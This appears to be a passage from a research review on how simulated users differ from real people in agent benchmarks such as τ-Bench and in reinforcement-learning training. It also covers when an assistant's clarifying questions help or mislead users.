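Simulated users also tend to give too much information in their first message. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in the customer's role in τ-Bench, the customer-service test. People might open with little more than a name and a request for help with a return, while simulators tended to give the email address, order number and date at once. Simulators were also less likely to complain when things went wrong. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. An assistant that practises on such simulators has less need to ask questions than it would with real customers.

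The results also depend on which people and which simulator researchers choose. In *Lost in Simulation*, by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), changing only the simulator moved the same agent's success rate on τ-Bench's retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. In a study with real people on 18 of the tasks, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and attributed 62% of the failures with people to the user, compared with 40% of those with simulators. Real users misunderstand their instructions or follow only part of them, which a benchmark with a perfectly informed user does not test.

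Simulators may also draw on knowledge that the users they imitate lack. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) had language models write the user's next message in real conversations where the assistant had agreed or disagreed with something the user believed. When the assistant had endorsed a belief that another model judged incorrect, 12% of the real users who replied pushed back, compared with 58% for the main simulator, which was based on a GPT model. That simulator therefore often disputed the belief it was supposed to hold. Two Claude simulators came closer to real users in how much more they objected to disagreement than to agreement, but they objected too often overall.

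Some evidence on simulated users is more positive. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compared simulators with people on 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing. Assistant ratings from simulators given a profile of the user's background and writing style correlated with human ratings at about 0.7. This is useful for ranking assistants, but it doesn't show that the simulated answers to a particular question are realistic.

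### When an explicit rule predicts the wrong reply

An explicit rule depends on predicting the user's reply, and a rule like REVOIR also has to predict corrections. If a request has five equally likely meanings, the right answer scores 1, and each question or correction subtracts 0.1, then asking first scores 0.9.

A conversation scores 0.9 if the user's correction gives the intended meaning, and 0.8 if it says only that the answer is wrong, because the assistant must then ask a question as well. Answering first has a 1 in 5 chance of being right. If 7% of corrections leave out the meaning, as with the default operator, answering first scores 0.914 on average, so under the rule the assistant answers. If 43% leave it out, as in the sessions with people, answering first scores only 0.886, and the assistant should have asked. The mistake is small here because one more question repairs it. It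 would be larger if users failed to notice the error, as Huang's results suggest they often would.

Predicted answers can also be better than the ones real users would give. In the tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, the simulated user answers in one sentence from a text about what the user meant, and replies that a question is irrelevant if the text doesn't cover it. A real person might guess instead. *Asking What Matters* gives the example of asking a typical software user about the internal state of a cache manager. The answer might be valuable, but the user can't supply it, so a rule that assumes a well-informed reply will overrate the question. Choudhury and colleagues ran a test in which different models asked and answered, but this covers only part of the problem because neither model is a person.

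A developer could correct the first of these mistakes by raising the rule's share of uninformative corrections from 7% to 43%, if someone has measured that share.

### Whether training on simulated users carries over to people

A learned policy has no such number to edit. If simulated users nearly always explain what is wrong, guessing first and waiting for the correction earns more reward in training than it would with real users, so the model may learn to ask too little.

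Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of simulator matters. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant by reinforcement learning with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results on writing tasks. The assistant trained with a model told to play a user won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58%. A larger simulator helped only if it was fine-tuned. The study shows that training with simulated users can fail to help real ones, but it doesn't show that such training teaches bad habits of asking, because the reward was for the general quality of the conversation.

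Fine-tuning on real messages isn't a complete solution either. Zhou and colleagues tested four simulators trained specifically to imitate people, and all four resembled people less than the best general models did. Zhou's team suspects that these small models had trouble following τ-Bench's complicated instructions.

The best evidence that a policy for asking can transfer comes from Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They removed some of the details from detailed descriptions of photographs and trained Qwen3-8B to recover them by questioning a simulated user. The simulated user knew the whole description but was told to answer only what the assistant asked. The reward was the share of the removed details that appeared in the final description. In simulation, the trained model recovered 78% of them, compared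 with 28% for the untrained model.

The researchers then showed photographs to 76 people, who described each one to the assistant and answered its questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, participants answered 2.81 questions per image instead of 4.90 and took 440 seconds instead of 534. The final generated images were also slightly closer to the originals. The questions and answers were longer, so participants read and wrote more words in total.

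This is good evidence about what to ask, but the study did not test when to ask, because the assistant kept asking until the participant stopped it. In simulation, the trained models recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the missing details when they could decide when to stop. The participants also had the photograph in front of them, which made them easier to question than a traveller who doesn't yet know what a shorter layover is worth would be.

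The simulated user's impatience also didn't match that of real people. In training, one version of the simulated user stopped answering at a random point, whatever the assistant had asked. Real people stopped sooner with the assistant that asked better questions, perhaps because they felt they had already said enough.

### When the question changes the user

Asking has an effect that even a perfect prediction of the answer would miss. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke one of their stated requirements, such as a price limit.

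People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were more likely to accept an error when it concerned a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. The recommendations they received also fitted their preferences better, which could justify accepting more of them, but not those that broke a requirement.

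The usual argument that a question can't make the expected result worse, if we ignore the time it takes to answer, assumes that the question changes only what the assistant knows. Suppose a question improves the recommendation by 0.03 on average, and the assistant breaks a requirement in 20% of cases, at a loss of 1 whenever the user doesn't notice. If users normally catch half of these errors but only a third after answering a question, the expected loss rises from 0.10 to 0.133. The question would then do slightly more harm than good, even before counting the user's time.
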